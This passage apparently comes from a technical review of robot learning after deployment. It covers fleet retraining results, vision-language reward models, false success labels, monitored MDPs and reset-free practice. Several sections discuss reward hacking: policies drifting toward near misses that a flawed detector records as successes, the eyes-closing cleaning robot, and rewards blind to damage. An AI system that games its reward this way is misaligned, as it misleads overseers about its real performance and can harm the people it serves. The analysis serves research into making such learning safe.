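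For each change, the arm made up to 800 new attempts with the old policy. The researchers then continued the original reinforcement learning on a computer, drawing half of each training batch from the new attempts and half from the old data. Each success rate in the table comes from at least 50 test grasps.

| Change | Original policy | After 50 attempts | After 400 | After 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
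| Checkerboard under the objects | 50% | 48% | 89% | 90% |
| Very bright light from the side | 32% | 16% | 58% | 63% |
| Longer, narrower gripper | 75% | 67% | 90% | 69% |
| Gripper moved 10 cm sideways | 43% | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| Transparent bottles | 49% | 43% | 58% | 66% |

Eight hundred attempts took about eight hours and amounted to less than 0.2% of the original data. A network trained from scratch on the same attempts succeeded at most 37% of the time, so the robot was relying on its earlier training.

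The smaller updates were unreliable. Julian and colleagues trained a separate policy for each combination of the five changes and six amounts of new data, and nine of the 30 policies did worse than the original. Some of the drops may be due to chance, because there were few test grasps. All five policies trained on 400 attempts improved on the original, but the policy for the longer gripper was worse again after 800. A developer would have to test an update before trusting it, even when the training data come from the conditions the robot now faces.

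### Sixteen robots and one shared policy

More recent projects pool the experience of many robots. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots. They started from $\pi_{0.5}$, the vision-language-action model that struggled with blurred images, and prepared it with 652.5 hours of earlier data, about a third of which showed failures. The robots then worked through the following cycle:

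1. Each robot attempts a task with the current policy. A person can take over if something goes wrong. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if it ends in success and 0 otherwise.
2. The robot uploads the attempt, which typically becomes available for training 41 seconds later.
3. A central computer trains a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state.
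4. The computer adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, using new attempts and earlier data in about equal amounts.
5. After every 50 training steps, the computer sends the new weights to all 16 robots, which load them between attempts.

The adjustment in step 4 aims for this policy:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

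Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the policy trained on human demonstrations, $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly that estimate counts. An action that was very unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays unlikely unless the critic's estimate for it is far higher than for the alternatives. This should keep the robot from drifting quickly into strange behaviour, but it gives no protection if the critic's estimate is high for a harmful action that was already common.

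Four of the eight tasks involved restocking grocery shelves, a freezer and a cooler. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each. Wang and colleagues varied the objects, clutter and layouts during testing. They compared their method with training on demonstrations alone and with two other ways of learning from experience, HG-DAgger and RECAP. In HG-DAgger, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the policy learns to imitate the corrections. RECAP, from the company Physical Intelligence, trains a network to predict success, uses the predictions to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected, and trains the policy with those labels as an extra input.

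| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| HG-DAgger | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| New method, earlier data only | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| New method, plus learning on the job | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of learning on the job. Of the 19 points gained over demonstrations alone, 12 came from making better use of data collected beforehand and 7 came from four more hours of work by the fleet (about 60 robot-hours). Most of those 7 points came from the long tasks.

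The 95% also includes partial credit, so it is not the share of attempts that succeeded. Grocery attempts counted as complete successes or failures, but human judges scored the long tasks step by step, giving 1 for a clean step, 0.5 for a step with a minor flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failed step. A robot that performs five of six steps perfectly and then fails to serve the tea scores 83%.

### Ninety-six robots and a phone box

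Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues tried to remove the need for human corrections in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), using up to 96 two-armed robots. For each task, they first trained a policy on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, the robots supplied all the actions used for learning, while operators labelled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

The update rule trains the policy to imitate the fleet's successful attempts, without using a critic. Failures determine which parts of those attempts the policy practises most. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the failure. It finds the ten most similar passages in the successful attempts, adds a second of context on either side, and trains the policy on them more often. For example, if a robot drops a charger while lowering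 it into a box, the policy trains more on recordings of robots in the fleet lowering a charger correctly.

The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting a phone away | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
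| Fitting screws to a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The final policies performed strongly, averaging about 17 points more than people operating the robots by remote control. For phone packing, the improvement is real but the remaining risk is uncertain, because two failures in 120 trials are compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.5% and 6%.

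The gains depended on the amount of experience and the details of the update rule. With only eight robots, the policies for the stool and the phone box ended up worse than before. Each robot collected data for the same amount of time, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of more data. With 16 robots, phone packing rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. It fell to 64.2% when the researchers switched off the search for relevant passages and let the policy imitate all successes equally. It also fell, to 75.0%, when they sent out new weights every 100 training steps instead of every 500.

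In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, RECAP averaged about 86% over the five tasks, compared with 81% for the starting policies and 97% for the new method. On phone packing, RECAP reached only 75.0%, below the starting policy. In both fleet studies, however, a rival team built the version of RECAP and gave it only one or two rounds of improvement, so these comparisons do not show how well it would do with more. Wang and colleagues credit Physical Intelligence's original with substantial gains on individual real-world tasks.

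Neither fleet study tested the position paper's main claim, that a learning robot copes better as the world changes. The robots practised a chosen set of tasks for hours or days, and the researchers tested them on the same tasks. The results show that experience on the job can improve a policy, but not that it can keep the policy working through five years of wear and rearranged furniture.

### A robot that updates itself and a fleet that engineers retrain

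"Learning after deployment" can mean two different things. A self-updating robot changes its own weights using its own experience, as the simulated pendulum did. In a retrained fleet, the robots send their experience to a central computer, which trains one shared policy and sends it back. Each robot runs a frozen policy between updates. Cursor Tab is also retrained centrally.

Behdin and colleagues prefer systems that decide for themselves when and how to update. They accept periodic retraining as continual learning if the system triggers it, but object to leaving the decision to engineers, because the robot then improves only when people notice a problem. Involving engineers has a safety benefit, though, because they can test the new policy and reject it.

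A fast update cycle leaves too little time to test each policy thoroughly. In an eight-hour run of the 16-robot system, half of the new policies reached a robot within 38 seconds of release and 99% within 55 seconds, which is too short for a test of a thousand stair climbs. A faulty update would also reach every robot at once, whereas a bad habit learned by a self-updating robot would affect only that robot. An operator could slow the cycle to one release a week, with a fixed set of tests and a trial on a few robots before each release. The test results would then apply to the policy running on customers' robots, at least until the next release.

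Central retraining is less suited to problems specific to one robot. If one robot in a fleet of 96 develops a weak elbow, it supplies only about 1% of the training data, so the shared policy learns mostly from healthy elbows. A robot that updates its own policy would always learn from its own elbow, but it would have far less experience to draw on, and a household might have to put up with its practice.

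RLT, another comparison method in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, is the closest thing to a self-updating robot in these studies. It keeps the large pretrained policy frozen and trains a small correction on top of it, using one robot's experience and some human help. It raised success at the charging task from 60.0% to 75.8%, compared with 97.5% for the fleet. But the researchers tested every method on robots that had taken no part in training, which is a poor test of RLT because its main attraction is that it can adapt to the robot it runs on.

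### Success without a measure of harm

All these results measure task completion. Wang and colleagues state that their method does not explicitly model the safety of the robot's actions. Its reward depends only on how an attempt ends, so damage during the attempt does not necessarily lower it, as with the robot that broke the vase. Their judges could lower a step's score for a minor flaw, but those scores were used for testing and did not affect the reward.

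The training objective also favours speed because it discounts the reward by a factor of 0.9999 per action. At 30 actions a second, finishing a task 24 seconds sooner raises the discounted reward by about 7%. The robots did become about 24 seconds faster on the long tasks, partly because fewer attempts failed and ran out of time. Speed is useful in a test area, but near people it can mean harder collisions, which the reward does not penalise.

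A policy that learns by imitating successes can also pick up their side effects. Suppose a robot packs a phone correctly but sweeps a cup off the table and breaks it. If the operator's label covers only the phone box, the attempt counts as a success, and the whole fleet can learn from that movement.

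## Whether a deployed robot has a reward signal it can trust

In the study with 96 robots, operators labelled every attempt as a success or a failure. Few households would do that for long, because even at ten seconds per task, a robot that attempts 100 tasks a day would need about 17 minutes of daily labelling. Without labels or a substitute, the robot cannot learn from its mistakes.

Engineers also need a record of a frozen policy's outcomes, so that they know when to retrain it. Monitoring takes much less information than learning because it requires only an average, which a person can estimate from a random sample, while a learning algorithm needs a verdict on each of many attempts. Checking 50 attempts in autumn and 50 in winter would reveal a fall in the success rate from 80% to 50% about nine times out of ten. Detecting a smaller fall, from 95% to 90%, equally reliably would take nearly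 600 checks in each season.

Behdin and colleagues' case for continual learning depends on a trustworthy reward. They warn that a degrading sensor may give misleading readings and corrupt whatever the system learns from them. If the reward is only delayed, they suggest, a system may still learn from its own estimates of how promising each situation is. They mainly criticize systems that keep running fixed policies despite having reliable feedback, such as revenue or click-through rates, but a household robot has no obvious equivalent of revenue.

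### Where a reward can come from

| Source of reward | What it needs in the field | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | The exact position of every object | No real building provides this, and estimates from cameras can be wrong |
| Added sensors | A switch, scale or tag wherever an outcome matters | Sensors wear out, and they miss every outcome that nobody wired up |
| Human labels | A person who watches each attempt | People get tired, and a label covers only the question they answer |
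| Learned success classifier | Example images of success and failure at the task | New lighting, objects or camera angles can confuse it |
| Vision-language reward model | A video of the attempt and a written instruction | It can mistake a near miss for a success |

A sensor can be very reliable at detecting one narrow fact. A switch in a drawer registers whether the drawer is open, but not whether the robot scratched the cabinet while opening it. A success classifier is more flexible because it learns from images, but *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small classifier trained for one task tends to overfit to how its training scenes look.

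A vision-language reward model scores how well a video matches a written instruction. In principle, it could cover every household task without new wiring or training, which makes it the most promising source of reward for a general-purpose robot, provided its scores are accurate enough.

### How accurately vision-language models score robots

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes from real robots of 14 types. Each model received a video and an instruction and had to score the outcome from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). A person had checked the correct score for each episode. The researchers measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score $\hat{r}_i$ and the correct score $r_i$ over $N$ episodes:

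$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \hat{r}_i - r_i \rvert$$

RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained for this purpose, was the most accurate model, with an error of 0.665. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained on robotics data, came eleventh with 0.906. The weakest model had an error of 1.607. These results date from January 2026 and exclude later models.

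A model with an average error of about 0.67 points might be one point off in two-thirds of episodes, or four points off in one-sixth of them. The second pattern would do far more damage to a learning robot, because a four-point error means scoring a complete failure as perfect, or the reverse.

Accuracy also varied greatly between settings. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one collection of pick-and-place videos but 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels. A customer's home is another new setting, so an average over 2,831 episodes recorded elsewhere is a poor guide to the error there.

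Part of the difficulty is that most robot recordings are successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them has few examples of failure to learn from. Lee and colleagues created such examples by altering recordings of successes. For instance, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put it on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. Without these artificial failures, the error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

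To test whether a reward model's accuracy affects learning, the researchers trained policies in simulation using reward models of varying quality. Across three manipulation tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Policies learned almost as well from a reward model's five-level progress score as from the simulator's true reward, but much less well from a reward model's verdict of success or failure. The correlation is good evidence that more accurate reward models produce better policies, but it doesn't show how accurate a model must be before a robot can safely learn from it unsupervised.

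They then ran reinforcement learning on a real arm, with a person or one of two models supplying the reward at the end of each attempt. Each success rate in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

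Neither task had appeared in training, so the gains from RoboReward 8B are impressive. With 20 trials, the gap between 50% and 75% could be due to chance, but the gap between 10% and 50% probably isn't. Both tasks were also short, with at most 70 steps per attempt, and Lee and colleagues leave longer, multi-stage tasks to future work.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made some obvious scoring mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed attempt, its answer included fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial visual evidence.

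The scoring rules also judge only the final state, so, like the reward for the 16-robot fleet, they can miss damage along the way.

### A reward model that judges during the attempt

Liang and colleagues trained their model, Robometer, on more than a million recordings of robots and people, including many failures. It estimates progress at every video frame and learns to pick the better of two attempts. These comparisons let it learn from failures that nobody has scored, since judging which of two attempts went better is easier than deciding whether a dropped cup counts as 40% or 60% of the task. The researchers also played parts of successful videos backwards to imitate a robot undoing its progress.

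Robometer is evidently better at recognising a task than at judging how well the robot did it. In scenes that were not in its training data, it picked the better of two attempts 82.5% of the time. When two videos showed different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time.

In the test most relevant to deployment, a real arm had to lift a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. Reinforcement learning steered a frozen pretrained policy for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. The reward model supplied the reward and decided when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. Success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. The test also measured how many of the successes recorded during learning were real.

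| Reward model | True successes recorded | False successes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

About 88% of the successes that RoboReward recorded were false. It often gave the full reward when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early. The policy still improved, so a robot can learn something from a very inaccurate reward signal.

The comparison comes from Robometer's own developers, and its setup may have put RoboReward at a disadvantage. RoboReward was trained to score an episode once, at the end, but here it had to detect success while the attempt was still in progress. Repeated checks make a false success more likely. If a detector has an independent 2% chance of a false success at each check, the chance of at least one in 30 checks is about 45%.

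Robometer's record of no false successes also rests on only 18 cases. By the method used earlier for clean test records, that is compatible with a true share of up to 15%. The counts leave out successes that the model missed.

In a second task, false successes kept the policy from improving. The arm had to put a toy ear of corn in a pot and then put the lid on. At first, it tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often scored this 5 out of 5, so the robot moved on to the lid. After learning from RoboReward's scores, the policy still succeeded only 20% of the time and often dropped the corn in other parts of the dish rack. With Robometer, success rose from 20% to 70%.

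Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer does not directly measure contact forces or how firmly the gripper holds an object. A gripper that squeezes a glass too hard may look the same on video as one that holds it gently, until the glass breaks. The researchers also did not train the model to recognise dangerous states, but they propose adding a separate safety output, which would require recordings labelled for safety.

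### When almost a third of recorded successes are false

A detector can look accurate and still fill the training data with mistakes. Suppose a robot succeeds at a new task 20% of the time. Its detector recognises 90% of successes and mislabels 10% of failures as successes. Out of 1,000 attempts:

- 200 succeed, and the detector records 180 of them as successes.
- 800 fail, and the detector records 80 of them as successes.

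The robot has 260 recorded successes, of which 80 (about 31%) are false. In general, if the true success rate is $p$, the detector recognises a share $s$ of successes and it mislabels a share $f$ of failures, the false share is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

With the same detector, 68% of reported successes are false when the robot succeeds 5% of the time, but under 3% are false when it succeeds 80% of the time. The success labels are therefore least reliable when the robot is doing badly, which is also when it most needs to learn.

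The effect on learning depends on which failures the detector mislabels. A simple learner might copy its recorded successes exactly, so its new success rate equals the share of true successes among them. If the detector's errors are random, the ratio of successes to failures grows by a factor of $0.9/0.1 = 9$ in each round, and the success rate rises from 20% to 69% and then to 95%.

Now suppose the errors are repeatable. Of the 800 failures, 80 are near misses, such as corn that lands behind the pot but looks on camera as if it went in. The detector records every near miss as a success and labels the other 720 failures correctly. As before, the first batch has 260 recorded successes, 31% of them false, but the later rounds are very different.

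| Rounds of learning | Random errors: true success | Random errors: recorded success | Repeatable errors: true success | Repeatable errors: recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% | 69% | 93% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% | 67% | 93% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 90% | 47% | 95% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 90% | 23% | 98% |

When its errors are repeatable, the detector accepts every near miss but only 90% of real successes, so each round of copying shifts the policy slightly towards near misses. After 20 rounds, the robot succeeds 23% of the time, but its recorded success rate is 98%. An algorithm that maximises the recorded reward directly also favours near misses, because the average recorded reward is 1 for a near miss and 0.9 for a real success. Near misses may also be quicker, which would raise their discounted reward.

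Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high score through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the task. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists it among five sources of accidents and gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. The robot doesn't need to intend to cheat, because the learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward.

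Real reward models probably make errors of both kinds. The mistakes researchers have reported, such as giving full reward for the wrong object or for a toy held above the towel, look repeatable. The corn experiment is the closest of these results to reward hacking on a physical robot, but it isn't a clear case. The policy was already dropping corn outside the pot before learning began, and its success rate stayed at 20%, so the false rewards may only have preserved an existing behavior.

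Requiring two detectors to agree would cut the false share in the first batch from 31% to about 5% if their errors were independent. Two models that learned from similar videos and share a camera would probably make many of the same errors, so a second viewpoint or a scale under the pot would be a better check. People can also inspect a few recorded successes before each update. If 31% are false, a random sample of ten has about a 97% chance of containing at least one, but the inspector can only recognize it if they can see that the corn is behind the pot.

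A frozen policy is much less exposed to this problem because it does not adapt to the detector's errors. With the detector above, the recorded success rate is $0.1 + 0.8p$, so an engineer who sees 26% can calculate that the true rate is 20%. This correction fails if the detector's error rates change. Suppose a dirty lens lowers the robot's true success rate from 80% to 50% and also raises the share of failures recorded as successes from 10% to 58%. The recorded rate stays at 74%, so the engineer does not see the decline. A policy and a detector that share a camera can easily fail together, so a person still needs to check a robot with a frozen policy occasionally.

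### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

In many buildings, a robot would receive reliable feedback in some places and none in others. Researchers model this with a monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP. A standard Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rules for what happens next and a reward that the learner always observes. A Mon-MDP adds a monitor, which determines whether the learner sees that reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) writes the observed reward at step $t$ as $\hat{r}^E_t$. It may be a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means "unobservable". The monitor can also have a reward of its own, $r^M_t$, such as a cost for asking a person. The learner should maximise

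$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r^E_t + r^M_t\big)\Big]$$

where $r^E_t$ is the true reward from the environment, even at steps where the learner sees only $\bot$. A broken cup is just as bad when no camera records it.

A missing reward is different from a reward of zero. In a task with sparse rewards, most steps score zero, but each zero is still information. If a developer's code records a missing reward as zero, a robot with sensors only in the kitchen will learn that tidying the bedroom is worthless. If the reward consists of penalties for damage, a robot with the same code will learn that careless movement carries no penalty wherever there are no sensors.

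A common method of exploration, in which the learner assumes that anything unfamiliar is valuable until experience corrects it, also fails when rewards are missing. *Beyond Optimism* gives an example with a small coin nearby, a large coin further away and a button that makes the coins' values visible. Every step carries a small penalty. Pressing the button earns no reward, but without pressing it the learner never discovers that the large coin is worth more, so it keeps taking the nearer one. For a household robot, the equivalent of pressing the button would be to ask, "Did I put this in the right place?"

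However, asking for the reward does not always reveal it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that earlier research on learners that incur a penalty for requesting feedback assumed a request would always reveal the reward. In a monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP), the reward may be visible only under certain conditions, such as in areas with suitable instruments.

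*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classifies a problem as solvable if at least one policy is optimal under every reward function that fits everything the learner could ever observe. Suppose a robot can put a vase on a shelf or on the floor but can never observe which the owner prefers. No policy is optimal under both preferences, so the robot can never know whether it is doing the right thing, however long it practises. The paper calls a problem "hopeless" if the reward is never visible.

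A learned reward model can estimate some of the missing rewards from the visible ones, but the robot then inherits the model's errors. Behdin and colleagues add that existing guarantees assume a monitor that depends only on current conditions. A householder who answers the first ten questions and ignores the eleventh violates that assumption if their silence is due to the earlier questions.

### Adapting without any reward

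A robot can correct some problems without a reward, as the program that rescaled a weakened arm's commands did. An earlier method changes the policy's own weights. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*, divided a policy network into an encoder $\pi_e$, which turns camera images into features, and a part that turns features into actions. They added a third part, $\pi_s$, which looks at the features before and after a movement and predicts which action $a_t$ the robot took. The training error is

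$$L = \ell\big(a_t,\; \pi_s(\pi_e(s_t), \pi_e(s_{t+1}))\big)$$

where $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are consecutive images and $\ell$ measures the distance between the true and predicted actions. The robot always has a record of the action it took, so it can compute this error anywhere. During training, the network learned from both the reward and the prediction task. After deployment, it updated the encoder at every step using the prediction error alone and left the action part unchanged.

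The researchers trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real arm, with 25 runs per condition. In a cube-pushing task, a patterned tablecloth changed the scene's appearance and greatly increased friction. The policy succeeded in 64% of runs without adaptation and 88% with it. Under moving disco lights, adaptation raised success from 72% to 84%. Domain randomization achieved 64% with the tablecloth and 68% under the lights. In simulation, when the object and the arm's mounting and speed all changed together, the success rate was 48% without adaptation and 76% with it.

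These useful gains depend on choosing a suitable prediction task. In all four altered versions of a simulated maze, predicting how far an image had been rotated helped the policy, while predicting the robot's actions made it worse. With a new ceiling texture, predicting actions lowered the average return from 166 to −508. A similar decline could occur in a customer's home if the robot had no reward signal, and its prediction error would not necessarily reveal it.

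Even a well-chosen prediction task contains no information about what people want. A robot can predict its own arm movements perfectly while wrongly clearing away full cups. Adapting to the kitchen lights may even help it do this more smoothly, because it will see the cups more clearly. Hansen and colleagues designed their method for changes in the environment, and it cannot detect a wrong goal, a change in the owner's preferences or damage the robot causes while it works.

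### Evidence that would settle the question

The most serious concern is that a policy trained on a reward model's scores would learn to exploit the model's errors, much as the trained adversaries learned to exploit weaknesses in walking policies. A laboratory could test this within weeks by training a robot on such scores for much longer than 40 minutes while people independently labelled a random sample of its attempts. If recorded success kept rising while the people's labels showed no improvement or a decline, the policy would be exploiting the reward model.

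Showing that a detector can be trusted in homes would take longer. To show with 95% confidence that it mislabels fewer than 1% of failures, people would have to find about 300 real failures and confirm that the detector had recorded none of them as a success. A robot that fails 5% of the time would need about 6,000 attempts to produce that many failures, which would take two months at 100 tasks a day. People would have to check the recorded successes as well as the recorded failures. They would also have to repeat the check after further learning, because a changed policy fails in different ways.

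The case for letting robots learn on the job would be much stronger if mislabelled failures stayed rare through months of learning in homes the reward model had never seen. The checkers would also have to record spills, breakages and collisions during successful attempts. If mislabelling became more common as the policies changed, a reward model would be better used to monitor frozen policies and select attempts for people to review before the next retraining.

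## What a failure costs when nothing resets the robot

In simulated training, a reset puts the bowl back on the table and the robot back on its feet. Outside the simulator, the robot has to begin each attempt wherever the last one ended, even if its reward signal is perfectly accurate. Because training relied on resets, the policy has little experience of the situations its own mistakes create. Practice also takes time, wears out joints and leaves people to clean up, none of which was a concern in simulation.

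### An arm that starts where it stopped

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, observed both problems on a small robot arm they built. One policy, "place", moves a cube from a marked square on the table into a tray. Another, "retrieve", moves it back, so each task sets up the other and the arm can practise alone. A camera-based detector scores every attempt, and a log records how long it took, how far the joints moved and whether a person had to help.

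The place policy succeeded the first time the researchers ran it on its own, but it failed all five times in the loop. Every demonstration it had learned from began with the arm in the same home position, but in the loop each attempt began wherever the previous one had left the arm. Adding a five-second return to the home position between attempts removed this failure.

The return restored the arm's starting position but not the cube's. When a person positioned the cube, the place policy succeeded in all ten trials. In later sessions in the loop, it succeeded in 28 of 47 attempts (60%). At a true success rate of 60%, ten successes in a row would occur about 0.6% of the time, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. A plausible cause is that the robot leaves the cube in more awkward positions than a person does, but the researchers did not test this. They also had to re-seat the arm's wrist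 partway through the sessions, which could have affected the results.

This result comes from one cheap arm handling one cube, and both policies learned from human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning can have the same weakness if all its training episodes start from a narrow set of states.

In a ten-minute pilot session, the retrieve policy failed twice in a row from the same state. Each time, the gripper hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without going low enough to grasp it. When a cube was in the tray, the scheduling program could only run retrieve again. Each attempt could last 48 seconds, and the program had no rule for when to stop retrying. The policy that kept guessing "shirt" was stuck in the same way, but repeated grasp attempts also wear out the robot's motors.

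Telrandhe and Sharma then retrained the retrieve policy with 25 extra demonstrations that began from failure states. The policy succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts after retraining, compared with 3 of 6 in the pilot. This improvement is encouraging, although the comparison was not controlled. In the later sessions, the robot also did not usually get stuck after a failure. The place policy succeeded in 8 of the 13 attempts that directly followed one of its own failures, about the same as its overall rate.

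### Putting mistakes into training

Before freezing a policy, a developer can start its training episodes from messy states as well as tidy ones. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes OmniReset, which generates a wide variety of starting states in a simulator and trains policies on them at large scale. According to Telrandhe and Sharma, the policies worked on real hardware without further training and retried robustly after a failure. The variety of starting states depends on a program that finds stable grasps, and that program can do poorly on objects with complicated shapes. OmniReset also varied the simulated physics less than many similar projects did, and it is still unclear whether the method works for two-armed tasks or hands with several fingers.

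A simpler option is to let the episode continue after a mistake. When developers train robots to navigate, a collision normally ends the episode and resets the scene. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for every collision but reset the scene only after a fixed number of collisions. With a reset at the second collision, the final success rate rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unseen simulated one. The policies also reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% with at least 36.7% fewer training steps.

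With a limit of 50 collisions, the policy did worse throughout training than under the usual rule, probably because a robot stuck against an obstacle produces many nearly identical failures. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on three real robots. It got through cluttered rooms where the usual method got stuck or collided, but the paper gives examples instead of success rates.

The results show that extra practice near obstacles makes a robot better at avoiding them, but every test ended at the first collision, so they don't show how the robot behaves after hitting something. The training data also excluded the first collision-free move after each collision, which is the move a robot has to make after it knocks over a chair in someone's hall.

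### Why a 98% success rate can be worse than 90%

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an irreversible state. Two states are connected if, from either one, some policy has a non-zero chance of reaching the other. A state is irreversible if it is not connected to the robot's normal starting states. An arm that pushes an object off the table and out of reach has entered an irreversible state, because no sequence of its actions can bring the object back.

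A success rate counts reversible and irreversible failures equally. If one household robot fails more often than another but can nearly always try again, it has the lower success rate, even if the other robot gets stuck every time it fails.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, with a reset after each attempt | 90% | 98% |
| Failures it can recover from | 9.9% | 0% |
| Failures that leave it stuck | 0.1% | 2% |
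| Average attempts before it needs rescuing | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance of a full day without getting stuck | 90% | 13% |
| Average tasks completed in a day if nobody rescues it | 86 | 43 |

A laboratory that resets the scene after every attempt would rank Robot B higher. In a home where everyone is out all day, Robot B completes half as many tasks. It reaches attempt number $i$ only if it has not got stuck before then, so the average number of tasks it completes is

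$$0.98 \times \big(1 + 0.98 + 0.98^2 + \cdots + 0.98^{99}\big) \approx 42.5$$

In the logs from Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, most failed place attempts ended quickly, with the cube landing beside the tray, and the robot could often try again. In a few cases the robot knocked the cube out of reach, and a person took 130 seconds to fix one of these. Both kinds of failure count equally in the success rate.

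Some irreversible actions are part of the robot's task, however, such as cracking an egg for an omelette. A robot can also bump into a child, back away and carry on working, and its sensors may register nothing irreversible. An algorithm that avoids irreversible states will therefore prevent some accidents, such as broken glasses, but it also needs a separate measure of harm to people and exceptions for tasks like cooking that require irreversible actions.

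### Learning to undo the task

If a robot could restore the scene itself, it could practise without a person. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, proposed training two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy learns to return the robot and its surroundings to the starting state. The method works as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
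2. Before the robot carries it out, a critic estimates how well the reset policy could restore the starting state afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this estimate is roughly the chance of getting back.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot takes the action.
4. If it is below the threshold, the algorithm cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.
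5. If the reset policy fails to restore the starting state after a set number of attempts, a person does it. This is a hard reset.

The algorithm therefore permits only the state-action pairs

$$\{(s,a) : Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}\}$$

where $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the critic's estimate and $Q_{\min}$ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, a robot pushing a puck near the edge of a table would stop short of a push that left only a 30% chance of getting the puck back. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the test. The idea resembles a safety filter with a backup controller, but the robot learns both the recovery and the estimate from experience, without a model of its physics.

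In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. In another simulated task, a two-legged "cheetah" learned to run on top of a cliff. With the method, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training and ended with a much higher reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

On the pushing task, allowing the reset policy four attempts instead of one cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. A robot that cannot free itself learns nothing from more attempts, so the best limit on attempts depends on how burdensome a hard reset is.

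The critic's estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar states, where they matter most. Eysenbach and colleagues used 20 critics and stopped the forward policy if any of them gave a low estimate. With only one critic, the robot failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many hard resets. Adding critics doesn't remove the underlying problem, because the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. For example, a kitchen robot may have to break a glass before it learns to avoid breaking others.

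The paper acknowledges that its method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block out of reach. Its experiments were all in simulation, where checking whether a reset has worked is easy.

### Practice without a person in the room

Training without resets can also stop a robot from practising the task it is meant to learn, even where nothing can break. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated robot to swing a ball on a string into a cup. With no resets and no reset policy, it eventually caught the ball and then kept it in the cup, earning the maximum reward at every step. It never practised the catch again, so it failed when a test began with the ball hanging below the cup.

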